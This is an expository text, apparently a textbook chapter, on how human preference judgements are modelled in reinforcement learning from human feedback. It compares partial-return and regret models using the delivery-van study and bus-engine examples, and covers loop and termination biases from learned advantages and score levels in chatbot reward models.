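At high mileage, the judges disagree because only the judge of long-run value counts the benefit of a fresh engine next month. An analyst who knew the rewards could easily tell the judges apart, but the analyst is still trying to find the rewards. A result of 47.9% fits both a judge of long-run value who faces the true costs and a judge of reward for whom keeping a worn engine is 0.08 worse than replacing it.

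The two readings lead to different policies. Suppose the second judge gave the answers, but the analyst reads them as rewards, assumes that replacement costs the same at either mileage and plans with γ = 0.9. The resulting policy keeps only 19% of worn engines instead of 48%, because the analyst has counted the future benefit of a fresh engine twice. If the analyst makes the opposite mistake and treats the first judge's 88.1% as a judgement of long-run consequences, the policy keeps 88% of worn engines.

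Using longer clips doesn't show whether a judge goes by regret or partial return. A judge who goes by regret sums advantages over a clip, and a judge who goes by partial return sums rewards. If the second judge's rewards equal the first judge's advantages, the two will give the same answers to every question, including comparisons with an empty clip. When the judge goes by regret, comparing every possible fragment determines the advantages, but an analyst who assumes partial return will report them as rewards. Judges may also do something in between. *SP3O* models people who look somewhat past the end of a clip without knowing the best way to continue.

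People's answers can sometimes rule out regret as the basis for their choices. The best action in any state has an advantage of zero, so a judge who goes by regret should choose the best action at low mileage and the best action at high mileage equally often. If people clearly prefer one of them, they are not judging by regret. Partial return can fit any answers that a regret judge gives, so no similar test can rule it out.

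## The delivery game and what people actually compare

If we know the rewards in advance, we can test whether people compare clips by partial return or by regret. Knox and colleagues did this by inventing a game, teaching people what everything in it was worth, and then asking them to compare short clips of play.

### Regret as a loss of value

The regret of one action is V(s) − Q(s,a), which is minus its advantage. The regret of a clip is the sum over its actions, and the regret model puts it into the logit formula:

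P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = logistic(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

When outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, the regret of one step is V(s) − (r + V(s')). A clip of three steps runs through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, so its regret is

V(s₀) − r₀ − V(s₁) + V(s₁) − r₁ − V(s₂) + V(s₂) − r₂ − V(s₃)

The values of the two middle states cancel:

regret = V(s₀) − (r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + V(s₃))

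This is the start value minus the sum of the partial return and the end value. It compares the best total the agent could have got from the start with the best total it can still get.

Knox and colleagues give the example of a car near a brick wall. Suppose the reward is −100 for a crash, −5 for a scrape and 0 for everything else. In the first clip, a car speeds towards the wall, and the clip stops just before a crash that the driver can no longer avoid. The partial return is 0, but the car's value has fallen from 0 to −100, so the regret is 100. In the second clip, a car that is already heading for the wall swerves and only scrapes it. The partial return is −5. A scrape was the best possible outcome when the clip began, so the start value was also −5 and the regret is 0. A judge who compares partial returns prefers the first clip 99.3% of the time, while one who compares regret almost always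 prefers the second.

If both clips start in the same state and end in the same state, the start and end values cancel in the comparison, so the two models make the same prediction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated human judges to compare whole trajectories of this kind so that the choice of model doesn't matter.

When outcomes depend on chance, good luck lowers an action's regret under the formula with start and end values, so buying a winning lottery ticket would have negative regret. The general definition avoids this because Q averages over the possible outcomes, so buying a ticket has the same regret whether it wins or loses.

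### Fifty people and a delivery van

In the game, a van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move costs 1, or 2 on brick. A coin is worth 1 and a roadblock costs 1. Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep costs 50, and either one ends the game. The researchers described these payoffs as dollars, told people that the aim was to make as much money as possible, and had them drive the van on practice maps.

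Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, mostly three moves long. A clip of a van driving three plain cells towards the destination has a partial return of −3, and so does a clip of a van driving three plain cells away from it. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 6, because each wrong move has a reward of −1 and adds another such move to the way back. Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree.

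The study recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. It excluded 58 who did badly on a quiz about the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences.

To score each model, the researchers gave it the true payoffs, fitted a single noise scale, and computed its cross-entropy loss on held-out answers. This loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer, so lower is better. A coin toss scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 56%. Regret describes people's answers better than partial return does, but it leaves most of the variation in them unexplained.

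People looked beyond the rewards inside a clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, their preferences still correlated with the change in value from start to end. Knox and colleagues also fitted a model with a free weight on each part of the regret formula. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the end value had a weight of 0.94 and the start value had a weight of −0.53. Those two weights would be 1 and −1 under the regret model, and both would be 0 under the partial return model. So people counted where the van ended up almost as heavily as what it earned, but gave its starting position only about half the weight it has in the regret model. The fitted model had a loss of 0.548.

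### Learning the payoffs back

The researchers next treated the payoffs as unknown, estimated six reward weights from the preferences, and computed the best way to drive under the estimated rewards. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With about 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often.

That comparison favors partial return more than it appears to, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of clip comparisons specifically to help it. The batch included clips that end early, which determine the constant that equal-length clips cannot. Without the second batch, partial return scored −12.7 and regret scored 0.999, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best driving scores 1.

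They also simulated judges in 100 random versions of the game. When the judges exactly followed the model the learner assumed, ten preferences led to near-optimal driving in 66 versions under regret and 52 under partial return. With 3,000 preferences, the counts rose to 96 and 91. When the learner assumed the wrong model, treating regret judgements as partial return did less harm than the reverse, probably because a learned advantage can itself serve as a reward.

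These results come from one small game whose players knew every payoff and could see the whole map. The instructions told them to maximize the van's final profit, which may have encouraged them to think ahead. Someone comparing two pieces of legal advice has no list of payoffs and can't see where each one leads. Regret is also harder to compute than partial return, because the learner has to find the best policy for every reward it considers. Knox and colleagues approximated this step with a set of policies computed in advance, and they expect a suitable set to be hard to find in complex tasks. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) has since applied regret to chatbots, on the grounds that people judge an answer against a better one they imagine.

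### Why regret reveals the best actions

The proof by Knox and colleagues that unlimited regret judgements identify the optimal policies works for clips of any fixed length and takes four steps:

1. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the clip is optimal.
2. A judge who chooses the clip with less regret more than half the time reveals a ranking of all clips. The optimal clips tie for first place.
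3. An action is optimal in a state exactly when some clip in first place contains it there.
4. A policy is optimal exactly when it uses only such actions. So every reward that reproduces the judge's answers has the same optimal policies as the judge's own reward.

The argument holds even without noise in the answers. It fails for partial return because the clip with the highest total may contain bad decisions. For example, a van may collect a coin while driving away from its destination. The argument also assumes that the judge can recognize an optimal clip, and Knox and colleagues accept that their players often couldn't. They designed the map so that bad driving would be easy to spot and the best driving hard to find.

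### What regret leaves open

With logistic noise of a known scale, regret judgements identify more than the optimal policies. Take clips of one action each, and let the scale be 1. The log-odds of preferring action a in state s to action b in state t are

A(s,a) − A(t,b)

Comparisons within and across states therefore determine every advantage up to a single constant. The best action in any state has an advantage of zero, which fixes the constant.

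In the two-state bus example, suppose the judge ignores the manager's private shocks and uses the ordinary advantage:

| | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Keep at low mileage | 0 | 0 |
| Replace at low mileage | −5 | −2.63 |
| Keep at high mileage | −3 | −0.37 |
| Replace at high mileage | −5 | 0 |

The judge prefers keeping a fresh engine to replacing it 93.3% of the time, and prefers keeping a worn engine to replacing a fresh one 90.6% of the time. An analyst can work out the advantages in the right-hand column from percentages like these, but not the rewards in the left-hand column, because potential shaping changes the rewards without changing any advantage.

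Harold Zurcher's choices left the same gap, one undetermined number per state. A judge who goes by regret reveals no more, even though the judge can compare a fresh engine with a worn one and Zurcher never faced that choice. The judge first subtracts the value of the starting state, so the benefit of having a fresh engine drops out before the comparison.

A judge who adds up rewards doesn't make this subtraction. If the clips differ in length and the noise is logistic, that judge's answers determine all four rewards. So we can learn less about the delivery players' rewards under the model that fits the players better. Knox and colleagues call regret "identifiable" because it determines the best policies in a given environment, which is a weaker requirement than determining the reward.

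The players' actual weights fall in between. A judge of buses who subtracts only 0.53 of the starting value, and otherwise follows the regret formula, would not see a tie between keeping a fresh engine and replacing a worn one. The two buses differ in value by 2.63, and the remaining 0.47 of that difference gives log-odds of 1.24, so the judge prefers keeping the fresh engine about 78% of the time. This preference depends on the difference in starting value, which pure regret removes, but an analyst can recover that difference only by knowing the weight. An analyst who assumed that the judge ignores starting values would estimate it at 1.24. The judge's answers fit any weight below 1, each with its own set of rewards. Knox and colleagues could estimate the weight only because they knew the payoffs.

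### Who drives after the clip ends

The regret model assumes that the judge imagines the best possible behaviour after the clip. *SP3O* instead assumes that the judge expects the agent to keep behaving as it has been.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such expectations matter by priming people with different beliefs about an agent's abilities. The priming significantly changed which behaviour people preferred. The paper's model replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under whatever policy the judge imagines.

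One of their examples is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Suppose arriving by the cliff road is worth 10, arriving by the inland road is worth 6, and going over the edge is worth −100. A judge who imagines a perfect driver values the cliff road 4 higher and prefers it 98% of the time. A judge who imagines a 5% chance of going over the edge values the cliff road at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 and prefers it only 18% of the time. Although both judges have the same rewards, an analyst who applies the regret model to the second judge will conclude that arriving by the cliff road is worth less than arriving by the inland one.

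It isn't obvious which belief a developer should want judges to hold. If the trained car will sometimes slip, the cautious judge gives better advice. Dandekar and colleagues found in simulations that judges who assume a perfect agent often produce worse policies than judges who estimate the agent's future abilities accurately. But a cautious judge's answers depend on a particular agent's abilities as well as the goal, so they may be out of date once the agent improves.

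*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It models people as adding their own estimate of the future to the partial return, and shows that an analyst can still infer their goals whatever they believe. The shaping formula may explain why. Let W(s) be the judge's estimate of the value of state s. If the judge compares one step with an empty clip that stays at the step's starting state, the log-odds are r + γW(s') − W(s). This is the true reward shaped by W, so it has the same optimal policies as the true reward even if W is badly mistaken. The cautious judge of the cliff road is a harder case, because that judge's belief affects how they assess the action itself.

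### Changing the judge

Instead of looking for the model that best describes people, researchers can try to get people to follow a chosen model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the delivery game to steer some groups towards partial return and others towards regret, and left a control group alone. The table gives the share of answers that match each model, first for the control group and then for the group steered towards that model.

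| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity next to each clip | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people to use the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train them, then switch to a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reword the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every control group, people's answers matched regret more often than partial return, which supports the original finding with new players. (Much of the research team was the same, and so was the main map.)

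Showing people the quantity worked well even though nobody told them to use it, but doing so requires the true rewards, which a developer doesn't have. Training used simpler names: "score so far" for partial return, and "biggest possible final score" for the version of regret that applies when both clips start in the same place. People practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12, before the real comparisons.

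When the researchers trained people on the van game and then moved them to a spaceship game with different payoffs, only the training on partial return carried over. People trained on regret found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves as less able to work out regret. They may simply have been tired. The control group was also at 73% already, which left less room for improvement.

The simplest method changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", one group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The wording about outcomes had a modest effect, and the wording about decisions had no clear effect. In a further experiment, the van could enter tunnels that sent it to a random exit. The wording about decisions again did not help, and the match with regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2%, a difference that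 could be due to chance.

The groups in all but the first experiment were small. Ten people gave about 50 answers each, and the significance tests treated the answers as independent, although answers from one person tend to resemble each other. In the training experiment, the quiz on the rules removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret. Learning to compute regret may also have taught people the game.

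### Is it fair to change the judge?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their methods change only how a person expresses their reward, not the reward itself. Their results give this some support, because if steering had only taught people the payoffs better, each steered group should have matched both partial return and regret more closely, but the groups steered towards partial return didn't move towards regret. No way of asking is neutral. "Which path do you prefer?" leaves people to decide what to compare, and in this game they mostly looked ahead, so a developer who wants to know about immediate outcomes may as well ask about them directly.

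However, the people trained on partial return showed only that they could work out which path had the highest score so far. This doesn't show that a person could report the immediate reward of a paragraph of medical advice separately from its consequences, with no list of rewards to consult. The people trained on partial return also said they agreed with their rule less often than those trained on regret did, with average ratings of 4.2 and 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. A developer who trains raters to add up rewards may collect answers that the raters themselves think are wrong.

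The bigger problem is checking that the training worked. In the delivery game, the researchers could count how many answers followed the rule because they had set the payoffs. In real use they couldn't, because the two kinds of judge can give identical answers. Like an anchor action, the instruction therefore gives the analyst a reason to make an assumption that the comparisons can't confirm.

An instruction that only some judges follow can also mislead. Suppose three judges in four follow the instruction to go by reward when they compare keeping a worn engine with replacing it, while the fourth keeps judging as the manager does. Judges who go by reward prefer keeping the engine 88.1% of the time, and those who judge as the manager does prefer it 47.9% of the time, so the group prefers it 78% of the time. An analyst who assumes that everyone followed the instruction will infer that the reward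 for keeping is higher by 1.27, when the actual difference is 2.

Even when people follow the chosen preference model perfectly, its gaps remain. The group trained on partial return followed that rule well, but its answers often produced poor reward functions because too few of its clips ended early to determine the constant in the reward. Adding 50 simulated comparisons with early endings improved the results.

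Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers could collect both kinds of judgement on purpose. Partial return tells us that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and regret tells us that buying a ticket was a mistake. The bus example shows how much this could add. Judges who go by reward put keeping a fresh engine 5 ahead of replacing it. Judges who go by regret put it only 2.63 ahead. The missing 2.37 is the discounted cost of having a worn engine next month, so

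γ · (V(low) − V(high)) = 2.37

The regret judgements also show that the best actions are to keep a fresh engine and replace a worn one. Keeping the fresh engine earns 5 more in immediate reward than replacing the worn one but gives up 2.37 later, so V(low) − V(high) = 5 − 2.37 = 2.63. Dividing 2.37 by 2.63 gives γ = 0.90. Neither kind of single-step comparison can identify γ alone, but the two together determine it.

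This requires judges who can switch between the two questions and answer both with equal noise. If they find the decision question harder and their noise doubles, the gap of 2.63 will look like 1.32, and the same steps will give a γ of about 2.8. An analyst would at least be able to tell from that value that something had gone wrong.

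## Grid worlds where a learned advantage is used as a reward

People in the delivery game judged clips more by regret than by partial return, but most software for learning from comparisons assumes partial return and gives the scores it learns to a planning algorithm as rewards. If people actually judged by regret, the scores that fit best are advantages. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent given exact advantages as rewards still ends up with the right behaviour, but one given learned advantages may go round in circles forever or stop too early.

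### Exact advantages

In every state the best action has an advantage of zero, and no action has a positive one. Knox and colleagues prove that when a reward has this property, an agent can simply take the highest-reward action in each state:

1. No reward is positive, so no plan can total more than 0.
2. Every state has an action with a reward of 0. An agent that always takes such an action totals exactly 0, so V(s) = 0 in every state.
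3. Therefore Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · 0 = r(s,a), and the action with the highest reward also has the highest Q.

If an advantage function is used as the reward, the actions with reward 0 are the ones that were optimal under the original reward, so the optimal policies are the same. Any discount factor γ gives these same optimal policies.

In the two-state bus example, a planner that uses the advantages as rewards keeps fresh engines and replaces worn ones, whether γ is 0.9 or 0. A planner that uses the true rewards with γ = 0 would keep every engine.

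The ordinary advantage, like the soft advantage, is the original reward after potential shaping with h = V. Ng and colleagues pointed out in 1999 that this potential makes learning easy, because every state then has a value of zero.

The analyst who read judgements of long-run value as rewards counted the future benefit of a fresh engine twice. The analyst had also assumed that replacement has the same payoff at either mileage, which moved the best score in one state away from zero. Exact advantages cause no double counting if the analyst leaves them unchanged, because every state is then worth zero and there is no future benefit to add.

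There is an exception when nothing is discounted. Suppose a robot can earn a reward of 10 by going through a door, and can wait in front of it without penalty. Waiting one step loses nothing, so waiting and going through both have an advantage of 0. A robot with advantages as its rewards would be indifferent between going through and waiting forever, even though waiting forever never earns the 10. Ng and colleagues excluded such cases by assuming that, without discounting, every policy eventually reaches an end state. A small penalty per step or a little discounting also solves the problem.

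### How a constant creates a loop

Learned scores only approximate the advantages. Comparisons of equal-length clips also leave a constant c undetermined, so the best score in a state may be above or below zero.

The constant c matters when an agent can return to an earlier state. Assume that outcomes are certain and there is no discounting. Around a loop, the start and end values cancel, so the advantages add up to the same total as the true rewards, and the constant adds c to that total for every step. If some loop has a positive total, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating it, so it avoids ending the episode. If every loop has a negative total, going on forever accumulates unlimited negative reward, so the agent tries to end the episode.

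In a corridor with a left cell, a right cell and then a goal, every move has a true reward of −1. Moving right has an advantage of 0 in both cells. Moving left from the right cell has an advantage of −2, because the agent then takes three moves in total to reach the goal instead of one.

| Constant added | Score for moving right | Score for moving back | Total for one round trip | What the planner does |
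|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Goes to the goal |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Goes to the goal |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +1 | Goes back and forth forever |

A greedy agent, which does no planning and takes the highest-scoring action in each cell, reaches the goal in all three cases.

Adding a negative constant to the advantage can make a planner end a task that should continue. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each round of a patrol and nothing after it switches itself off, and γ = 0.9. Patrolling forever is worth 10, so patrolling has an advantage of 0 and switching off has an advantage of −10. If the constant is −1.5, patrolling forever totals −15 and switching off totals −11.5, so the planner switches the robot off. If the constant is −0.5, the totals are −5 and −10.5, and the robot keeps patrolling. Discounting limits the total penalty for repeating a loop, so a slightly negative constant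 does no harm here.

A greedy agent can get stuck when the learned advantage is wrong. Suppose a learning error gives bumping into the wall of the left cell a score of −0.2 and moving right a score of −0.3. A greedy agent will bump into the wall forever, while a planner adds up −0.2 for every bump and moves right instead. So planning should do at least as well as greedy action when its bias towards or against ending the episode suits the task, and no better when it doesn't.

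Knox and colleagues tested this prediction on 90 tiny grid worlds, three or five cells high and one or two wide. In 60 of them it was best to end the episode eventually, and in the other 30 it was best to go on forever. Simulated judges who went by regret supplied 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons of clips one or two steps long, with or without noise, which made 1,080 runs in all. Planning and greedy action did equally well in 1,005 of them. Of the 75 runs with a difference, 73 went in the predicted direction, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal. (The paper's table of predictions has the two methods the other way round, which contradicts the reasoning beside it and is probably a slip.)

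The result of 73 out of 75 is weaker support than it seems, because the hypothesis came from a close study of 90 small grid worlds, apparently the same ones used to test it. But the argument about loops is sound without the experiment. It is less clear how a developer could use it, because Knox and colleagues don't know what determines the loop totals in learned scores, and a developer would also need to know whether the task should end.

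### Scoring the time after the end

One way to remove the bias is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores in that state, so that the best score is always 0. In the 90 grid worlds, this eliminated every difference between planning and greedy action. Knox and colleagues still advise against it, because it is only justified if the judges went by regret. If judges of the buses added up rewards instead, the subtraction would change the scores for keeping and replacing a worn engine from −3 and −5 to 0 and −2, and the planner would never replace an engine. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* has a similar example, in which the agent ends up with the wrong goal because an analyst wrongly assumes that judges compare advantages.

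They prefer the remedy that already helped partial return, which is to include clips that end early and fill the remaining time with idle steps in an absorbing state, each with a reward of 0.

In one three-step clip from the corridor, the robot moves from the right cell to the goal and then sits idle for two steps. In another, it starts in the left cell and moves right, left and right again. Their regrets are 0 and 2, so judges prefer the first clip 88.1% of the time. If a constant of 1.5 were added to every move and idle steps stayed fixed at 0, the clips would score 1.5 and 2.5. The model would then predict that judges prefer the first clip only 26.9% of the time, so the comparisons rule out this constant.

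Knox and colleagues tested the remedy in 30 larger grid worlds with three-step clips and compared it with training on data without the clips that ended early. Including the idle steps significantly improved planning at every data set size except the smallest, 300 comparisons, and made little difference to the greedy agent. (They attribute the improvement to the greedy agent in a caption, but to planning in the text and appendix.) The best score in each state also moved closer to zero but did not reach it, so some bias remained.

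The idle steps supply a known score, as the payoff of zero for quitting a serial does. Economists needed a known payoff in every state, but here one known score is enough to fix the constant because judges compare clips from different states.

Researchers had already found this bias in imitation learning, where an agent earns rewards for steps that a classifier can't distinguish from an expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that one common reward formula is always positive and encourages loops, while another is always negative and encourages early endings. In their example, the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to a goal. With γ = 0.99, the agent will copy the expert rather than loop back to the first state once only if the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the second. With a fully trained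 classifier, it is 63%. They fix this by learning a reward for the absorbing state instead of assuming it is zero. The same idea could work for comparisons if γ is below 1, since a constant that also applies after the end favours neither stopping nor continuing.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias, and argues that rewards which can take either sign avoid both. Kostrikov and colleagues had found that agents often learn to finish early even with such rewards, because early in training the classifier easily recognizes the agent's steps and gives mostly negative rewards. Scores learned from comparisons can also take either sign, but the corridor example shows that this doesn't prevent bias.

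A bias towards or against ending episodes can also make a method look better than it is. According to the documentation for imitation, a software library for reward learning, an agent in some popular test tasks needs to learn only whether the reward is positive or negative. By default, the library does not allow training from preferences when episodes vary in length.

Related problems occur when developers score each step of a language model's written solution. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that some ways of combining step scores led models to keep adding steps, while another led them to write everything as a single step. *Stop Summation* (2025) traces a similar collapse to a baseline that penalized answers with more steps.

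### Faster learning from a shaped reward

Using the advantage as a reward changes how quickly an agent learns, even when the final behaviour is the same. Q-learning keeps an estimate of Q for each action in each state and, after every step, moves that estimate towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. With ordinary rewards, learning takes many rounds because the agent must learn the value of later states before it can value earlier ones correctly. With exact advantages as rewards, every state is worth 0. If the estimates also start at 0, outcomes are certain, and each update completely replaces the old estimate, the agent can learn each Q exactly by trying the action once.

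Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning in 100 grid worlds, with advantages learned from 100,000 comparisons by noiseless simulated judges. Q-learning learned faster when these advantages were the reward than when it used the true rewards, and fastest with the exact advantages. The comparison slightly favours the advantages, because the researchers tuned the settings on ten learned advantage functions. The greedy agent did better than Q-learning with any of the three rewards, since it could use the learned advantages immediately.

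Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that shaping a reward with a potential h has the same effect on Q-learning as starting the estimates at h. Using exact advantages as rewards is therefore like using the true rewards and starting with the correct value of every state. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this equivalence may not hold for neural networks or for agents whose choices depend on the absolute level of Q. Where it does hold, the agent learns faster because it in effect starts with the judges' knowledge of how good each state is, which they needed in order to judge by regret.

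If developers are sure judges go by regret, acting greedily on the scores is simpler and avoids the problem with the constant. But if the judges add up rewards, a greedy agent will pursue only immediate reward, and in the bus example it would keep every worn engine. Planning with the scores as rewards can work for both kinds of judge if the constant is close to right, but for judges who add up rewards, γ must also be right. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why methods based on partial return have worked so well, including in chatbot training. But they warn developers against relying on the partial return model, because learned scores often contain an arbitrary bias towards or against ending, even with the idle steps included. They considered the warning especially important because learning from human feedback was then the main safeguard for language models.

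## Rating whole chatbot responses

A planner that adds up learned scores over many steps may loop or stop too early. Standard chatbot training avoids this by treating each reply as a one-step task. This simplifies training but leaves one number undetermined for every prompt and relies on several assumptions that developers seldom state.

### A free score level for every prompt

Because raters normally compare answers to the same prompt x, a score r(x,y) fits their choices no better than r(x,y) + f(x), for any function f of the prompt. The function f also has no effect on the usual final step of training. For each prompt, the developer looks for the answer probabilities π(y|x) that maximize

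Σ π(y|x) · r(x,y) − β · Σ π(y|x) · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

where both sums run over the possible answers and π₀ is the chatbot before this step. The second sum is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. At the maximum, r(x,y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) is the same for every answer, much as in the entropy problem that led to the softmax. Therefore

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

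where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding f(x) to the scores multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Suppose the original chatbot gives two answers equally often, their scores are 2 and 1, and β = 1. The trained chatbot gives them 73% and 27% of the time, and it would do the same if the scores were 102 and 101.

Developers also use reward models to filter training data. This requires comparing scores across prompts, so f matters. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took four answers to each of 378 prompts, with each answer rated by humans for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% of answers that a reward model scored highest. Across six open reward models, the average rating of the kept answers ranged from 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one. They then subtracted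 from each score the average score of some other answers to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the kept answers by 0.07 to 0.33.

So the score levels contained useful information, even in the three models that had learned from pairwise preferences. Comparisons within prompts can't have determined those levels, but a network that learns to recognize a bad answer to one prompt presumably gives low scores to similar answers to other prompts. The levels were still far from right. Nearly all of the remaining shortfall from the best selection came from choosing the wrong prompts rather than from misranking answers to the same prompt.

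Ratings can supply the average quality of each prompt's answers, which comparisons between those answers don't provide. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one model to match both the average rating of each prompt's answers and the differences between them, and a second model to match only the differences. At the larger of two model sizes, the first model selected answers rated 0.12 higher on average than those the second selected. It was slightly less accurate at ranking answers to the same prompt (75.3% against 76.1%), so a developer who chose between the models by that accuracy would pick the worse one for filtering.

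Raters could also compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows this, and shows that such pairs tend to have larger score differences. If these comparisons linked all the prompts, the scores would be determined up to a single constant added to all of them. But how answers to one prompt scored relative to answers to another would depend on the standard raters use. A rater who judges by regret would see the best possible answers to a hopeless question and an easy one as equal, because neither could be improved. A rater who judges by usefulness would prefer the answer to the easy question.

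The free levels also matter in training if the developer plans over several turns, because a reply influences which prompt comes next. In the printer example, guessing had a long-run value of 5.71 and asking had 9.00. Suppose f adds 5 to the score of every reply to a user whose printer still doesn't work after a failed fix. Guessing leads to two such turns, so its total rises by 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 5 = 8.55, to 14.26. The planner would then choose guessing over asking. Comparing two answers to the same prompt would not reveal the mistake.

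### What one score per response assumes

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) argues that chatbot training inherited many of its assumptions from control engineering, where a reward is a stable function and an optimal solution exists. But human preferences drift, and nobody can write down the best possible answer to most prompts. The standard method also makes five more specific assumptions.

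| Assumption | What it allows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| One response is one action | One score for the whole text | A rater may like one paragraph and dislike the next |
| Later turns have no weight (γ = 0) | Training on separate prompts, without predicting users' replies | A useful first reply may please nobody at once |
| Noise is logistic, with one scale | Converting percentages into score differences | Raters may be less certain about some subjects |
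| Raters share one utility | Pooling everyone's comparisons | Two opposed groups look like one undecided rater |
| Comparisons cover what the trained chatbot will write | Trusting the scores during training | Training can make a rare answer common |

The assumption that one response is one action is the easiest to defend. A chatbot writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, but the user replies only when the answer is complete. Knox and colleagues therefore treat writing the tokens as a way of selecting one long action. (How to divide credit among the tokens is a separate problem.)

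### Reading the score as an advantage

Knox and colleagues call the choice of γ = 0 for conversational systems such as ChatGPT "an unexplained decision". Their earlier proof implies that comparisons of single replies by immediate reward can't justify this choice.

They propose that raters judge by regret instead. The fitted score is then an advantage, which already includes the effect of a reply on later turns, so a chatbot that gives the highest-scoring reply at each turn does what is best for the whole conversation. The developer can run the same code as before but no longer has to justify setting γ = 0, because any γ gives the same best replies when advantages serve as rewards.

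This argument is exact only for a chatbot that always gives the best reply. The optimal advantage is calculated as if every later reply will be the best one, but the KL penalty keeps some probability on worse replies, so a conversation will usually go less well than that.

The proposal also requires difficult judgments from raters. To judge a clarifying question by its advantage, a rater has to predict how the user will answer and what the chatbot will do with the answer, then decide how much a later success is worth now.

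These predictions can change which reply a rater prefers. Suppose the outcome of the printer conversation is uncertain. If the question leads to a repair, asking is worth 9.00. If it doesn't, and the later turns are worth 1 each, asking is worth 1.71. A rater will prefer asking to guessing, which is worth 5.71, only if they think the chance of a repair is above 55%. If the question always leads to a repair but the rater thinks it does so half the time, they will choose asking in 41% of comparisons instead of 96%. The fitted scores will then favour guessing, even though the rater cares about the whole conversation.

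In a later paper, *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) question whether ordinary labels include enough foresight. They note that raters usually see only the conversation so far, and suspect that this favours complete but presumptuous answers over clarifying questions. For example, a chatbot may assume which sport a user means by "football" instead of asking.

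Their alternative is to let the conversation continue before anyone judges it:

1. The chatbot produces several possible replies, some of them clarifying questions.
2. Simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, answer the questions.
3. The chatbot gives each user a final answer.
4. The preferred first reply is the one that leads the most users to the answer they wanted. A direct answer wins ties, so the chatbot doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

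Zhang and colleagues trained three language models this way and tested them on 1,960 questions, many of them ambiguous. The models' F1 scores, which penalize both wrong and missing answers, were 4 to 5% higher than with training on standard labels. In a further test, the method made models 3% more accurate at deciding when to ask.

If standard labels already contained the correct value of later turns, showing those turns should not have helped, so the result is some evidence against reading ordinary scores as accurate advantages. The evidence about people is indirect because the study derived its new labels from simulated users and known answers. These labels also measure the value of a question when a particular chatbot asks it, and that chatbot may make poor use of the user's reply. The labels may be out of date once the chatbot improves, as with the cautious judge of the cliff road.

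### Feedback on longer conversations

Preference data still mostly concern one reply at a time. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers normally collect a preference only at the last turn of a conversation. If they collect one at every turn, the conversation usually continues from the preferred reply, and developers can split it into many separate training prompts. *MUSIC* (2025) likewise finds that widely used data sets consist mainly of single-turn pairs, or pairs of longer conversations that differ only in the final turn.

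When two conversations differ only in the final reply, everything before it is part of the prompt. Comparing them can't measure the quality of the earlier turns, because f can take any value for each prompt. *MUSIC* addresses this by generating pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. Reward models trained on these pairs agreed better with strong AI judges about long conversations and did no worse on single replies.

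Comparing whole conversations still doesn't show which turn deserves the credit. If all the conversations begin with the same prompt and judges add up the rewards, the comparisons identify the rewards only up to potential shaping, as with complete histories of a bus. A score that credits the clarifying question would fit the data just as well as one that credits the eventual repair.

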